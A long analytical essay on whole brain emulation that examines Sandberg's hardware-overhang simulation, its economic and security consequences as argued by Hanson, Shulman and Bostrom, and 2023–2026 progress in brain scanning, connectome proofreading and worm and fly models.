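With Nordhaus's data, successful emulations arrive slightly earlier, but many more runs never produce one. This is probably partly because the computing curves level off lower, so brains that need a lot of computing are never emulated. In the main version, such brains are often emulated late, with computing as the last technology to arrive. The runs that still succeed are the easy ones, in which computers are ready early and the science causes the delay, so modelling comes last in half of them. Because so many runs fail, the share of all runs that end with an overhang is again about a third. The most extreme overshoots are smaller because computers never become as powerful.

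The plain exponential, by contrast, follows the long-term trend and misses the faster progress after 2000, so computing becomes cheap enough only in the next century. By then scanning and modelling have usually been ready for decades. Overshoots are mild, and the arrival date depends almost entirely on how much computing an emulation needs.

The simulation therefore gives no stable estimate of how likely an overhang is. Changing the shape of one price curve moves the middle date by 51 years and nearly eliminates the overhang. Sandberg points out that a faster exponential would have the opposite effect, because hardware would be ready early and the date would depend on scanning and modelling. He could have got a faster exponential by fitting separate curves to recent years, but he could then have produced almost any rate by choosing where to split the data.

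### Hanson's objection

Hanson praised the simulation but called its minimum price for computing "crazy implausible". At that price, living cells would still compute far more cheaply than machines, although evolution has hardly optimised them. He also objected that a capped budget implies an economy that stops growing.

Hanson quotes a median date of 2059, with quartiles of 2047 and 2074. These dates come from an earlier version of the paper, which used Nordhaus's data, and Sandberg later moved those results to an appendix. Hanson also complained that Sandberg didn't state the chance that emulation never becomes possible. The later version gives that chance as 51% with Nordhaus's data.

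A reader defended the floor by pointing out that an emulation calculates the behaviour of the brain's parts, which can take vastly more work than the parts do themselves. Computers could therefore be far better than brains at most tasks and still need a lot of computation to imitate one. This is a fair reply for very detailed emulations, but at level 4 or 5 the program simulates cells and segments of cells, and the extra work is much smaller.

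Sandberg answered in the same discussion that he had tried joining several exponentials. But if a curve can bend at a future date, where there are no data, it can bend in any direction and still fit the past equally well. The only way to avoid this is to assume that the latest growth rate lasts forever, which he found unsatisfactory. He suggested asking experts for the upper limits of computing and using their answers to set the height of the curve.

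Hanson is right that the failures follow from the choice of curve, and Sandberg himself warns against taking the 20% seriously as a bound. The fixed budget matters less, because an economy growing at 3% a year is 4.4 times larger after fifty years, which is worth about five years of falling computer prices if computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. If prices never reached a floor, even if they fell more slowly than before, most of the failed runs would probably succeed late, with computing last and no overhang. But computers would also keep improving during a long wait for a scan or a model, so the overhang in those runs would keep growing.

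### One scenario by hand

A single case is easier to follow than the random draws. Suppose emulation needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the level 4 figure. An Nvidia H100 performs up to 67 trillion FLOP/s, so running one emulation in real time would take about 15,000 of them. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $450 million.

The price is about right. Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025, updated October 2026) reports quotes of $27,000 to $40,000. A whole machine would cost more, since chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, clusters and buildings (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). The calculation also assumes that the chips run at full speed, which they rarely do.

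According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general. At that rate the $450 million falls to $1 million after 8.8 doublings, or 22 years, in about 2048. If the scan is ready but the model arrives only in 2064, Sandberg's middle date, the delay is 16 years, or 6.4 doublings. By the 2^(D/T) rule, $1 million then buys hardware for about 84 emulations, at roughly $12,000 each.

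The answer depends heavily on the doubling time and the level of detail. For the chips that companies have bought since 2023, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3. It hardly improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

| Computing needed for one emulation | Doubling time | Hardware cost in 2026 | Year the cost reaches $1 million | Emulations per $1 million in 2064 |
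|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s (level 4) | 1.7 years | $450 million | 2041 | 12,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (level 4) | 2.5 years | $450 million | 2048 | 84 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (level 4) | 5 years | $450 million | 2070 | 0.4 |
| 10^22 FLOP/s (level 5) | 1.7 years | $4.5 trillion | 2064 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 FLOP/s (level 5) | 2.5 years | $4.5 trillion | 2081 | 0.008 |

At level 5, the centre of Sandberg's range, even the fast recent rate leaves almost no overhang in 2064. His simulation produces large overhangs because its middle computing curve is much steeper than anything in the table. An H100 bought for $30,000 provides about 2.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, that figure would have to double every 15 months until 2100 to reach his middle scenario, but only every 3.3 years to reach the middle scenario from Nordhaus's data. Recent progress falls between these two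 rates, so the true probability of enormous overshoots probably lies between the probabilities the two scenarios imply.

Memory may also limit emulations more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI finds that memory capacity and speed per chip have doubled only about every four years, while processing power per chip has doubled every 2.3 years. If so, sixteen years of waiting would produce an overhang closer to 16-fold than 84-fold.

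### Guesses in, guesses out

Sandberg describes his results as "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", meaning that they follow from his own guesses. Running the program 100,000 times averages out the noise from the random draws but adds no knowledge about brains. For example, he found that modelling holds things up much more often than scanning. But he started both in the same year and gave modelling three times the spread, so long delays in modelling are bound to be more common. He varied only the computing trend, so his results don't show how the shares would change if modelling took 15 years, give or take ten.

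The three technologies are also nearly independent in the simulation, where the only link is a shared starting year for scanning and modelling. Sandberg suggests adding a feedback between scanning and modelling, since better scans would help neuroscientists, who could then tell engineers what to scan for. Cheap computers might also speed up both, as they sped up research on neural networks. Links like these would narrow the gaps between the arrival dates and shrink the overhang.

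The simulation also leaves out any link between the level of detail and how long the model takes to find, so detail affects only the computing requirement. A run can therefore combine an emulation that needs little computing with a model that takes a century to find, and such runs produce the enormous overshoots. They would be rare if the emulations that need the least computing were also the easiest to model. But a coarse model can be harder to find than a detailed one, because the physics of molecules is well understood, whereas a program that replaces a whole group of neurons has to capture what the group does. In that case, emulations that need little computing would tend to have late models, and extreme overshoots would be more common than in the simulation.

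The budget covers only computing. Sandberg notes that scanning would also need money, and that a better model would estimate its limits from real research funding. Emulation might be delayed for years after computers became cheap enough, because nobody would pay for the microscopes.

### A price is not a stock

Overshoot measures how many emulations one million dollars can run, not whether enough computing is for sale to spend a thousand or a million times that sum. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), but an H100 would cost much the same if there were only one million of them.

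Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year. After three years at these rates, manufacturers would be selling nearly 16 times as much computing power, and a million dollars would buy just over three times as much. Most of the difference comes from buyers spending more, and that growth would end if spending levelled off.

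In the scenario that ends in 2064, the hardware for ten million emulations would cost about $120 billion at pre-breakthrough prices. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is slightly more than total spending on AI chips in the second half of 2025. The market may be much larger by 2064, but an order of that size would still compete with every other use of the same chips.

Recent experience suggests that prices would rise quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, because AI companies wanted more computing than suppliers had. Chips of every type had sold out for rental without a long contract. Rents kept rising, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160% for the H200, a later version of the H100, and 35% for the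 H100. Purchase prices can rise too. Nvidia launched one of its workstation chips at about $8,565 in March 2025 and listed it at $16,000 in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. These prices rose even though newer chips kept offering more performance per dollar.

Emulations could push hardware prices up much further, because each one could earn a wage. If an emulation is worth having whenever its hardware costs less than a million dollars, buyers in the 2064 scenario could pay up to 84 times the old price. Their bids would raise the price long before emulations filled every machine, and falling wages would lower the most that buyers would pay. A million dollars would then run far fewer than 84 emulations, and much of the gain would go to whoever already owned the chips.

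## What a sudden arrival would change, and which research to speed up

If emulations arrived suddenly, whoever had the technology and the chips at the start would make most of the early decisions. Companies, workers and governments would not have the years to respond that a gradual arrival would give them. Since 2010, several writers have examined these consequences and whether funding some kinds of research ahead of others could make a gradual arrival more likely.

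### What a lead would be worth

The debate of 2008 was about how long the first team could stay ahead. Spare hardware makes a lead of any given length more useful, because the team can run its emulations faster. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon uses the example of the four-year lead that the United States had in building nuclear weapons. Emulations running at a thousand times real time would experience those four years as 4,000. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gives a team six months and a speed of 100,000 times real time, which comes to 50,000 subjective years. Both imagine a responsible team that uses the time to work out how to make advanced AI safe, but a less scrupulous team could use it to develop weapons.

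These speeds need a very large overhang. At the Roadmap's level 4, one emulation at a thousand times real time needs 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 15 million H100s, roughly the world's total at the start of 2026. In the scenario that ends in 2064, that much computing power would cost about $12 million. Even then, the processors of an emulation at 100,000 times real time would have to be within three metres of each other, so Bostrom's team would have to pack the equivalent of 1.5 billion H100s into that space. A real leader would probably run many copies at moderate speeds, which helps with work that can be divided but can't replace 50,000 years of continuous thought.

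Bostrom also points out that an overhang helps small projects, because being able to afford the largest computers is no longer much of an advantage. So although a sudden arrival would favour whoever succeeded first, that could be any of many groups. He considers this a danger because he thinks large projects may be more likely to handle the technology safely.

### Wages

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, predicts that once factories can make substitutes for workers, the economy could double every month or even every week, instead of every 15 years. Human wages would fall to the cost of the competing machines, and he thinks only drastic intervention across the whole world could prevent this. People who owned shares or land could still live well, but someone with no savings would get nothing from this growth. If investments doubled every month along with the economy,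 $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year.

A gradual arrival would give people time to become owners, or governments time to make them owners. Suppose the hardware for an emulation lasts five years and electricity is free. When that hardware costs $1 million, an emulation costs $200,000 a year and competes only with very well-paid people. If computing was the last technology to arrive and its price halves every two and a half years, the annual cost takes ten years to fall to $12,500. With the 256-fold overhang of the earlier example, it starts below $800.

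Wages in general would fall more slowly than that figure implies. Ten million emulations would add only about 0.3% to a world workforce of some 3.6 billion, and buyers would bid up the price of the chips. Pay could collapse within months in the few professions that emulations entered first, such as law or programming. Emulations would affect most other workers only as manufacturers built more machines, and new chip factories take years to build.

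### Law and security

Emulations raise legal questions that no court has answered. Hanson asks whether a new copy should receive the resources it needs as a gift or a loan, and whether it should end if it can't repay. If a copy commits a crime and then ends, a court might hold other copies of the same person responsible. He also expects emulations to be obsessed with theft, because a thief could torture or interrogate a stolen copy, or put it to work competing with the original. If emulations stayed rare and expensive for years, judges could work through such cases one at a time, but after a sudden arrival there might be millions of copies before the first ruling.

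Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. A large overhang would make theft more dangerous, since each stolen machine could run more emulated workers or soldiers.

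Bostrom thinks a fast transition would make a "singleton" more likely, meaning a single authority at the top of the world order. This could be an advantage, since a singleton could prevent later wars and arms races, but whether it would be good depends on who ran it.

### A few people, copied many times

In his talk, Hanson estimates that most emulations would be copies of about 300 people, selected from seven billion, and calculates that the richest person's share of the world's wealth would rise from 0.02% to 3%. He also says that the people copied first might gain an advantage by filling many roles and building up experience before anyone else. A sudden arrival would strengthen this early advantage, and the first people copied would be whoever the leading team had scanned.

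Shulman argues that the copies might also act together. He expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members accept being deleted or reset for the sake of a shared goal.

Owners might get several times as much work from the same hardware by starting a fresh copy of an alert emulation for each short task and deleting it afterwards. They could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest, or alter the software to imitate the effects of a drug or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so this kind of experimentation only works if owners can delete the failures and reuse the machines.

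Many people would refuse to be deleted, but Shulman thinks some would accept it. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks survival depends on psychological similarity might regard being deleted while last night's copy carries on as no worse than forgetting an evening. The survey didn't cover dying so that a different copy of oneself could continue, which a superorganism often requires.

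Once copying has driven wages down to the price of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for machines. Emulations that refuse to be deleted can then no longer afford to run. A country could ban deleting emulations, but if economies double within weeks, a country that allowed it would soon be much richer and stronger.

Finally, copies of one saved state begin with the same loyalties, which their owners can test in staged situations. If each copy works for a short time before a fresh one replaces it, its views have no time to drift. A government could staff its army and police this way, with as many as one officer for every resident. Shulman says it could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Two states that distrusted each other could also exchange treaty inspectors and reset them regularly so that they couldn't pass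 on unrelated secrets.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argues that shared values are hard to maintain. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty is strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones, and people with identical values can still coordinate badly. He also argues that short-lived copies would be bad for innovation, because emulations learn by adapting to particular jobs and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single copy that is good at the average task may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

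He also thinks contracts, property rights and trade would provide most of the gains. Before it is copied, an emulation could agree that its copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from copies of other people. He accepts that copies trained for the same work would coordinate a little better, but sees no reason for this to extend to whole civilisations.

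Bostrom suggests that copies of one versatile person could still specialise, for example as accountants and electrical engineers, if each were trained separately, although all of them would have the same underlying talents. He also notes that superorganisms gain most where the law forbids deleting emulations against their will. Other employers would have to keep paying for obsolete workers, while a superorganism's members would delete themselves.

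Hanson's reply is convincing for ordinary business, where contracts can replace shared values, but weaker for police and soldiers. A copy that agreed in the morning to end that night may change its mind, and somebody has to enforce the agreement. Guards also have less need to innovate. In the first months after a sudden arrival, courts might not yet recognise contracts with emulations, so groups that didn't need contracts would have an advantage.

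The larger the overhang, the more emulated officers a government could afford. In the 2064 scenario, the hardware for one officer per resident in a country of ten million would cost about $120 billion at the old prices. If computing had been the last technology to arrive, and each emulation needed a million dollars of hardware, the same force would cost $10 trillion.

### Hanson's choice to skip the transition

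Hanson's 2012 talk covers only the period after things have settled down, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) concentrates on the same period. He wants to apply standard economics, which he thinks is most reliable at predicting competitive markets with little regulation. This focus leaves out most of what depends on the overhang, because wages would eventually fall to the cost of hardware whether computing or modelling came last.

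When an audience member asked whether the transition itself would be manageable, Hanson replied that people's ability to cope with change limits how fast an economy can grow. A farmer living when the economy doubled every thousand years might have thought today's growth impossible to handle. Hanson's answer is reasonable for markets, where companies can't sell to customers who haven't adapted, but a government that wanted an army of emulations, or a company that used them only for its own research, wouldn't have to wait for anyone else to adapt.

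### Making computing come last

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg suggested that societies could prepare for a late breakthrough, perhaps even by deliberately slowing the improvement of computers, but he doubted that anyone would want to. He preferred to bring emulation forward by working harder on scanning and the relevant neuroscience, so that both would be ready while computing power was still the limiting factor.

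In the 2064 scenario, the overhang would halve for every two and a half years sooner that researchers finished the model. Finishing five years sooner would reduce it from 84 emulations per million dollars to 21, and removing it entirely would require finishing 16 years sooner. If emulation needed level 5 detail and computing prices kept halving at the same rate, there would be no overhang in 2064 to reduce. Speeding up scanning would achieve nothing if modelling finished last, and in Sandberg's simulation modelling finished last four times as often as scanning did. Salamon also thinks neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck and that hardware is hard to influence.

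Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that developing emulation earlier is probably safer, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because the first emulations would then be more numerous. This conflicts with Hanson's ranking, because having many scans ready before a working model would give the widest choice of people to copy but the least warning. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software, provided that people can keep the computers secure.

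Bostrom is less sure that anyone should promote emulation. He thinks emulations might be safer than AI because people understand human abilities better and because an emulation might inherit human motives. But humans can be selfish and cruel, and nobody knows how a person would behave after being copied and greatly sped up. He also considers whether emulation would bring a slower transition, since emulations use hardware less efficiently than AI can and so might leave a smaller overhang. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on this chapter, expresses doubt that it would be slower. An earlier post in the series, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, compares emulation to stealing advanced technology from a locked room, where the thief's lock-picking skills improve gradually but yield nothing until the door opens and all the technology becomes available at once.

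Bostrom's main difficulty is that emulation would not remove the risk from AI, which somebody would probably still develop later. Let E be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, A the chance if AI comes first, and B the chance when AI arrives in a world that already has emulations. Developing emulation first is safer only if

E + (1 − E)·B < A

If A is 20% and E is 10%, for example, B has to be below about 11%, so emulations would have to nearly halve the danger from AI to be worth their own risk. Bostrom thinks they would reduce it, because large numbers of them could think quickly about how to control AI, but he can't say whether they would reduce it enough. He thinks promoting emulation is most attractive to people who are very pessimistic about humans controlling AI and who expect the two technologies to arrive at about the same time. AI has since advanced much faster than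 emulation, so the two are now unlikely to arrive together.

### Partial success

Research on emulation could also speed up AI. Bostrom worries that it would produce neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any person. Its builders might not understand how it worked, and it would have no human motives by default. Salamon noted that better hardware, imaging and neuroscience all help brain-like AI as well as emulation. Sandberg considered this possibility in 2010 and thought it relatively good news, because AI that arrived early would have less spare hardware to run on.

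Recent critics have turned the worry into a case against all emulation research. An emulation has to reproduce many cell types and processes, and researchers will get these right one at a time. Long before they can emulate a complete person, they will know enough to copy parts of what makes brains intelligent, and AI developers are better placed than anyone to use that knowledge. The research would therefore do harm until it fully succeeded, and most projects would probably stop short of that. Leaving out the slow processes behind learning would avoid the danger, but the emulation would be of little use. Filling gaps with machine learning is also risky, because it might produce a capable mind that was only partly human.

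Some defenders of brain mapping accept much of this but make an exception for connectomes. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to use a fairly uniform learning method, and small laboratories can already study samples of it. So a map of a whole brain would teach us more about the older regions that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. That might help people design AI with better motives without making it much more capable. The critics reply that funders have often been wrong about which research would speed up AI.

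Even if the defenders are right, their exception works against Sandberg's plan. It favours mapping brains without studying the rules by which they learn, but an emulation needs both the map and the rules. Scans would accumulate and computers would get cheaper until a model of learning was the only thing missing. To avoid that overhang, researchers would have to work out how brains learn, which is the knowledge the critics most want to keep from AI developers.

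## 2023–2026: how far scanning and modelling have come

Scanning has advanced faster than modelling in recent years. Engineers can now estimate how many microscopes it would take to scan a human brain, and software has removed much of the labour of turning images into a connectome. Nobody can estimate what it would take to work out the rules by which brain cells learn. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

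### Imaging a whole brain

Complete connectomes exist only for very small nervous systems. Researchers have mapped about ten *C. elegans* worms, which have some 300 neurons each, and the brains of a few fruit flies. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map that also traces how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. For mice and people, the largest detailed maps cover about a cubic millimetre, or one five-hundredth of a mouse brain and about a millionth of a human one.

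The newest electron microscopes scan tissue with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that, at the higher speed, twenty machines running day and night would take about four years (80 microscope-years) to image a mouse brain in voxels 10 nanometres wide. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

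This figure is probably too low, and the lower speed would double it. The same authors also extrapolate from an Allen Institute project that plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two such microscopes. They expect a whole mouse brain to occupy 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. This implies 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years for a human brain.

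Expansion microscopy does the same job with light, after swelling the tissue with a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. After a 16-fold expansion in every direction, an ordinary light microscope can pick out details about 20 nanometres wide. In 2025 a team used this method, which they call LICONN, to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed a human brain would take 890,000 microscope-years. The team used a standard microscope. A faster one, ExA-SPIM, records 56 times as many voxels per second, which would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

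No team has yet combined ExA-SPIM's speed with 16-fold expansion. ExA-SPIM reached that speed on tissue expanded only three- or fourfold, at which it could not separate the finest nerve fibres. A human brain expanded 16-fold would fill almost five cubic metres, and technicians would have to keep the gel from distorting the tissue throughout. The figure of 16,000 is therefore an engineering target, while the electron microscope figures describe existing machines.

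The table applies the three speeds to larger brains, including the roughly 90-cubic-centimetre brain of the macaque, a monkey often used in brain research.

| Brain | Electron microscope (microscope-years) | LICONN at its 2025 speed | LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 80 | 370 | 7 |
| Macaque | 14,000 | 67,000 | 1,200 |
| Human | 190,000 | 890,000 | 16,000 |

Electron microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and about as much again to maintain for three to five years. If each one lasted five years, a human scan would need about 38,000 of them, costing $38 billion to $770 billion including maintenance. ExA-SPIM microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so using 3,200 of them for five years would cost less than a billion dollars, excluding staff, chemicals and data storage.

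These totals assume that one pass over the tissue collects everything the model needs. Researchers using expansion microscopy have labelled more than 20 proteins in one specimen by staining and imaging it repeatedly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of such labels. If a human scan took ten rounds of imaging, the 16,000 microscope-years would become 160,000. The amount of scanning needed therefore depends partly on what modellers learn about which molecules matter.

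### Tracing the neurons

After imaging, software follows each neuron from slice to slice. It can split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours because its branches are longer and more tangled. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

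In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognise plausible neuron shapes. It scores the shape that joining two fragments would produce and rejects implausible joins. The developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would need about 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, the rate that Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreading, this would cost about $74 million. At the old speed, it would cost $6.2 billion, close to the bottom of the Wellcome Trust's range.

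If PATHFINDER works as well on other images as on the high-quality set its developers used, it has made proofreading a mouse brain affordable. Proofreading a human brain would still take 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion, so making that affordable would require roughly another hundredfold improvement.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to give each neuron genes for a random combination of 18 proteins, which act as a barcode. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron even if a slice between them is missing. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But viruses injected into the bloodstream currently reach only 5–20% of brain cells. The neurons must also produce the proteins while they are alive, so a person would need the treatment before being scanned,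 and it couldn't help with brains already preserved.

Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, but later in the same essay gives the cost of the first one as "the low hundreds of millions". Multiplying by a thousand gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. At those prices a project would probably scan very few people, so all the early copies would come from a handful of templates.

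### What the animal models reproduce

Researchers have had a connectome of *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2026 nobody had emulated the worm faithfully. One of the most complete attempts is BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence introduced in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into tiny segments, and includes 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let charged particles cross a cell's membrane). The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and based the settings of the others on similar cells. It then adjusted the connections between neurons until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

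The simulated worm has 96 muscles and reproduces only one behaviour, moving in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. The match with the recordings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many different settings of the connections could produce the same activity.

The worm's wiring diagram lacks much of what a modeller needs. One team activated neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those predicted from the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. Direct recordings could fill the gap, but the best ones cover about half the worm's neurons, and only for minutes. Recording is difficult because a crawling worm swings its head by almost twice its own width every second and bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

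Modellers have had more success with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, and his colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The team set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. The model correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly on feeding and antenna grooming. The wiring evidently carries a lot of information about these quick reactions. But the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out direct electrical connections between cells, most effects of modulating chemicals, and learning.

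Eon Systems, the startup with the simulated fly, built on this work. The March 2026 announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, calls the result a brain upload and gives the brain model's accuracy as 95%. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step, and credits other laboratories for the connectome and the brain models. Nothing in this account suggests that Eon had solved the problems the earlier models left open.

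A brain model also omits the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 neurons in males. The June 2026 map suggests that local circuits throughout the nervous system coordinate much of the fly's behaviour, so a simulated body that moves realistically when controlled only by a brain model must get some of its coordination from other parts of the software.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group used a neural network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. A convincing video of a walking fly is therefore poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain.

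Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. The largest mouse models so far do not emulate any particular mouse. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. They built it from databases of cell types and connections between regions, because nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse cortex. The 2024 human-scale simulation was based on even less data about wiring. The researchers guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one team member's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

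### Rules that act over hours and days

None of these models learns the way the living animal does. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons form and lose synapses over days and weeks. To find the rules behind these changes, researchers would ideally watch the same synapses in a living brain for days, in enough detail to see their molecules change. Electron and expansion microscopy provide that detail only in dead tissue, so each sample shows a single moment. Methods that work in living animals record activity but miss most of the chemistry.

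Most existing rules therefore come from experiments on isolated cells or slices of brain. In the best-known rule, a connection strengthens when the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. Simple versions of this rule fail when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Better versions exist, but a rule that fits a brain slice may not hold in a living animal behaving normally.

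A neuron's behaviour can depend on events from hours earlier. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the example of taste aversion. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new will avoid that taste, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. New tastes set off two chemical processes in certain neurons, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds mattered would collect data that made no sense.

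Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to work out the rules by which brain cells learn. Suppose that ten factors, such as recent firing, sleep and stress hormones, affect learning, and that each has three levels. Testing every combination once would take 3^10, or about 59,000, measurements for each type of cell. With a thousand cell types and $100 per measurement, the cost would be $5.9 billion. If only five factors matter, it would be $24 million.

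Small errors in these rules could also accumulate. If a rule strengthened a connection by an extra 1% a day, the connection would be almost 38 times too strong after a subjective year. Real brains have ways of correcting such drift, which an emulation would also have to reproduce. Uncorrected errors could cause the slow slide into insanity that Yudkowsky worried about in 2008.

### Uploading with and without understanding

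Byrnes thinks these difficulties make it very hard to upload a brain without understanding it. In Hanson's approach, engineers would rebuild the brain from its measured parts, without needing to know what each part was for. The software would be an enormous database of cells and their properties. The alternative is to work out the brain's learning methods first, write them as ordinary readable programs, and use a scan to fill in what a particular person has learned.

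His main argument is that when a simulation fails, engineers need to know what the circuit does to tell what is missing and whether it matters. Otherwise they see only that the output is wrong, and any of thousands of details might be the cause. Certain neurons, for example, release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses when a baby suckles. Researchers took about twenty years to build a model that produced these pulses from the properties of individual cells, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to explain. The cells turned out to signal through their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Decades of work on about thirty neurons that control a lobster's stomach have still not fully explained how the neurons work together.

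Byrnes also questions the idea that a few types of component make up all the brain's circuits. If there are as many kinds of neuron and synapse as there are circuits with distinct jobs, measuring every kind is no easier than understanding the circuits. He doubts that the circuits can have more than a few thousand distinct jobs, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the whole body.

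Hanson defends his approach in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, arguing that evolution designed brains to process signals reliably, so the physical properties that carry signals should be largely isolated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears already work on this principle, and he expects the same of artificial brain cells. Shiu's fly model supports his argument, since a very crude neuron model was enough to predict most of the results.

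The comparison with artificial ears is less convincing for learning. A patient's living brain adapts to the implant over months, which makes up for the implant's faults. An emulation is entirely artificial, so it can adapt only if its learning rules are already right. The fly model's successes also involve fast reactions, so Byrnes could still be right about everything that takes hours.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested avoiding the dispute by training an artificial neural network to behave exactly like one well-observed mouse, then training a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. This would need enormous amounts of data. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 steps of neural activity. They estimated that predicting 180 steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

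A Stanford initiative announced in November 2026 also depends on training. It aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data that scientists plan to collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model that only learned to match the recordings would be a simulation in the Roadmap's sense, and could fail in situations they didn't cover.

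### Whether animals would come first

Schons expects animal emulations to come before human ones, whereas the argument for a sharp transition assumes that success is all or nothing, with no animal emulations to warn people. With about $100 million, a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, Schons's optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse, at about $1 billion, and the late 2040s for a human, at tens of billions. The mouse could take ten years longer than that, and the human 20 to 50 years longer. These dates are for generic brains assembled from many individuals' data. A generic human emulation would have no one's education or work experience, so it would have to learn a job, which it could do only if its learning rules were right.

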